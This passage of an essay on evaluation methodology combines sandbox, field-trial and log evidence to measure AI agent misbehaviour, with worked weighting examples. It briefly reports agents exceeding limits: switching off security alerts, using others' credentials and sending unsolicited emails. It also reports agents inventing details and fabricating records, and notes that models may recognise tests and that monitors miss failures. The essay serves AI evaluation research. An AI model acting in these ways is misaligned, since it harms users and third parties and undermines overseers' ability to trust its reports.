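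Another approach is to test many treatments on one population. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8 per cent of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. The comparison between programmes is unusually fair, but it applies only to people who had already joined a gym.

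A trial can also vary the amount of a treatment. In an income experiment in New Jersey, researchers assigned families to a control group or to one of eight combinations of a guaranteed income and a rate at which it shrank as earnings rose. They wanted to measure responses across the whole range so they could estimate the effects of combinations they had not tried.

### Predictions made before the results

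Milkman and colleagues also asked impartial judges to predict which programmes would work best, and the judges failed. Without a record of their predictions, many people would probably have found the results obvious.

Researchers can test a model in the same way. Todd and Wolpin (2006) built a model of how Mexican parents decide whether to send their children to school. They fitted it only to data from before a school subsidy began, then compared its predictions of the subsidy's effects with the results of a randomised trial. The predictions were close, which made it more reasonable to use the model to predict the effects of untried subsidies.

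In their study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues recorded three hypotheses in advance. They expected their forecasts to be more accurate than both the assumption of no change and the estimates from OpenAI's challenging prompts. They also expected no new kind of misbehaviour to appear in more than about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT traffic. On average, the forecasts were more accurate than the estimates from the challenging prompts, but not more accurate than the assumption of no change.

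### Using an experiment to correct other data

*Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) uses data from Tennessee's class-size experiment, with test scores only up to third grade. It also uses New York school records that go up to eighth grade, but pupils there were not randomly assigned to classes. In Tennessee, third graders in small classes scored 0.181 higher than other third graders, while in New York they scored 0.087 lower. By eighth grade, the New York pupils who had been in small classes were 0.183 behind.

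One explanation is that New York schools put weaker pupils in small classes. If so, and if small classes help as much there as in Tennessee, the bias in New York's third-grade comparison is −0.087 − 0.181 = −0.268. Researchers can then estimate how much of a third-grade gap normally lasts until eighth grade, and remove that part of the bias:

corrected effect = eighth-grade gap − share that lasts × third-grade bias

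If 80 per cent lasted, the corrected effect would be −0.183 + 0.8 × 0.268, or about +0.03. If only 60 per cent lasted, it would be about −0.02. This calculation is simplified and the shares are invented. The full method also gave a positive effect.

The correction assumes that the same hidden differences between pupils affect both early and later scores. It would miss a difference that appears only later, such as how much help pupils get with harder homework. Unlike the surrogate index, the method does not assume that small classes affect later scores only through early scores.

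It also requires the Tennessee result to apply in New York. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether this assumption fails or the New York comparison is biased. They assume the comparison is biased, which is plausible for class sizes but would need a separate defence for an AI agent whose sandbox differs greatly from its workplace.

A later version, *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025), estimates that making third-grade classes 25 per cent smaller raises the high-school graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points. Adjusting for pupils' recorded characteristics had not changed the uncorrected estimates, so the experiment supplied information that the school records lacked.

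### Weighing a biased estimate against a noisy one

Suppose a sandbox experiment warns agents that they will lose credit if they ask for help. The warning raises the share of forms on which agents invent a detail by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point. A small field trial finds a rise of 8 points, with a standard error of 5. The field estimate is noisier but unbiased. From experience, the researchers think the sandbox estimate could be biased in either direction, and they put the standard deviation of that bias at 8 points.

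They can weight each estimate by its precision, counting uncertainty about bias as well as sampling error:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + uncertainty about bias²)

The sandbox gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 64) = 0.0154 and the field trial gets 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04. The sandbox therefore has 28 per cent of the total weight. The combined estimate is 0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 8, or about 11.3, and its standard error is 1 ÷ √(0.0154 + 0.04), or about 4.2. If the researchers had ignored the possible bias, they would have reported 19.5, close to the sandbox result of 20, with a standard error of 1.

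They could then spend more money in several ways:

| Next step | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 4.25 |
| Unlimited sandbox runs | 11.4 | 4.24 |
| Four times as much field data, with the same result | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| Measure the sandbox's bias as +10, give or take 3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

More sandbox runs would barely help, because they reduce sampling error but not bias. To measure the bias, the researchers could run the same comparison in the sandbox and the field for several similar warnings and see how much the results usually differ. They would then subtract the bias of 10 from the sandbox estimate before combining it with the field result.

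The combined estimate depends heavily on the figure of 8 for the uncertainty about bias. With a figure of 4, it would have been 15.1. The researchers should therefore choose the figure before they see the results and report how the answer changes with other figures. They should also check that the two estimates are compatible. Here the estimates differ by 12 points, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(65 + 25), or about 9.5, so the gap is not surprising. A gap of 30 points would suggest that something was wrong with one of the studies, and averaging the estimates would hide the problem.

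Economists use more elaborate versions of this calculation. In a study of a school-choice programme in Massachusetts, Bruhn (2020) combined the results of admission lotteries with information about students who had not entered the lotteries, to estimate more accurately how the effects differed.

### What AI evaluators now combine

In December 2026, OpenAI described three sources of evidence about whether its models behave as intended:

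- Fixed tests check for known failures, such as getting round a restriction or misleading a user. They make it easy to compare models, but a model may recognise them.
- Observation during training and real use covers a wider range of tasks. In one case, an agent told not to send Slack messages also switched off security alerts. But monitors miss some failures, and OpenAI's own researchers use agents differently from most customers.
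- Auditor agents change a task repeatedly to provoke misbehaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records for lost data.

These sources complement one another. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new test from it. But an auditor that tries thousands of variations can show only that a failure is possible, not how often users will encounter it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it resolves disagreements between the sources, which is the hardest part of combining them.

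Full logs can show why test results differ from results in real use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examines a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Researchers used language models to search the logs of 13 agents for grading errors, then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had ambiguous instructions, inconsistent policies, or errors in the database or grading. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

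The search began with tasks that almost every agent had failed, so it was more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them, and the corrected figure may be somewhat too high. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, had similar scores, but in the logs customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

The same paper recommends that researchers decide what claim the logs are meant to test, make sure the logs include everything the agent was told, and have people check the automatic labels on logs that were not used to write the labelling rules. It then recommends counting how often each behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. Even a strong association does not show that the behaviour caused the failure, so researchers may need to go back to the sandbox and vary the behaviour.

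### What a study should report

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations: state which ability the evaluation measures, record every human intervention, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent in real time, hold dry runs, and report the cost. Almost every earlier study they surveyed lacked at least one important element, such as public logs. They also suggest reporting success rates for a given budget where possible, since one success after many expensive attempts means something different from one success on the first try.

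In a paper written as a mock trial of economics, List proposes that researchers explain four things about any study: how they selected their subjects, how many dropped out or did not comply, how natural the task and setting were, and what must stay the same if someone expands the programme. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality*, ask psychologists to state which people, materials, procedures and circumstances they expect a finding to apply to, and why.

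| What readers need to know | List | Kapoor and colleagues | Constraints on generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers chose the subjects or models | Yes | No | Partly |
| Who dropped out, or which runs stopped early | Yes | Partly, through logs | No |
| Where else the result should apply | Yes | Partly, through the stated ability | Yes |
| What would change at a larger scale | Yes | Only cost | No |
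| What happened during each run | Partly | Yes | No |

The lists suit different kinds of study. Kapoor and colleagues want readers to be able to judge one complicated run, while List wants them to be able to apply an average effect elsewhere. An agent experiment that estimates a treatment effect in the open world needs both lists. For example, researchers should report how many runs they abandoned, since dropping every run in which the scaffold crashed could make an agent look more reliable than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a useful requirement that authors say what further evidence would justify a broader claim.

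List thinks that once authors have met his conditions, critics should have to name a relevant difference between settings. In his mock trial, a prosecutor dismisses Louis Pasteur's successful test of an anthrax vaccine because all 50 sheep were white. Pasteur replies that a sheep's colour plays no role in his theory. For AI agents, this rule seems too generous to authors, because no theory yet shows which features of a prompt or scaffold are irrelevant.

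### A programme for one behaviour

Kapoor and colleagues suspected that their agent invented a phone number because it would lose credit for asking for help. Researchers could test whether such warnings cause agents to invent details in ordinary work:

| Stage | What the researchers do | Result that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Read a random sample of real runs in which a required detail was missing | Agents invent details just as often without a warning |
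| Sandbox | Randomise the warning across ten models and several kinds of form | The warning has no effect, or affects only one model |
| Realistic replay | Use real forms with simulated tools, and randomly remove signs of a test | The effect disappears when the signs do |
| Field trial | Record a forecast, then randomise the warning across tasks at several companies | The effect is close to zero or outside the forecast range |
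| Wider use | Randomise how many agents each company uses | Staff can't answer all the questions, and agents without a warning start inventing details too |

The logs are a weak test, because companies may give the warning mainly for certain tasks. They are still worth reading first, since they show which forms cause trouble and how often. If the field result falls outside the forecast range, the researchers should test the surprising cases again in the sandbox before they run a larger trial.

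In the last two stages, a person should check every form before it leaves the company. The experiment can still work if the researchers record what the agent wrote before anyone corrects it. But if the agents learn about the checks, they may behave differently, so the researchers should look for signs of this in the logs.

### Cost, bystanders and shared errors

Such a programme costs much more than a benchmark, and few groups could afford it for every behaviour. The weighting example suggests that a team that has already run thousands of sandbox trials should spend its remaining money on measuring the bias or on a modest field trial. Reading logs closely can also cost less than running more trials, as the paper on log analysis argues.

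Field trials can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor that can immediately stop an agent reduces this risk. No field trial is acceptable for some behaviours, such as attacks on other companies' computers. To study these, researchers have to rely on sandboxes, audits and past incidents, and should report their uncertainty about bias instead of treating it as zero.

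Agreement between sources is also less reassuring if they share an error. Williams and colleagues used the same automatic graders for their forecasts and for real traffic. Suppose a model misbehaves 40 times in 100,000 replies, and the grader catches half of these in both settings. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 20 in 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect although the true rate is twice as high.

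In the weighting example, a shared error with a standard deviation of 4 points would raise the standard error of the combined estimate from 4.2 to 5.8. More data from the same two sources could not bring it below 4. A similar risk arises in the paper on log analysis, because its judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from the same companies as some of the agents they judged and might have missed the same things those agents missed. People can expose such errors by reading a random sample of logs, as with a faulty monitor.
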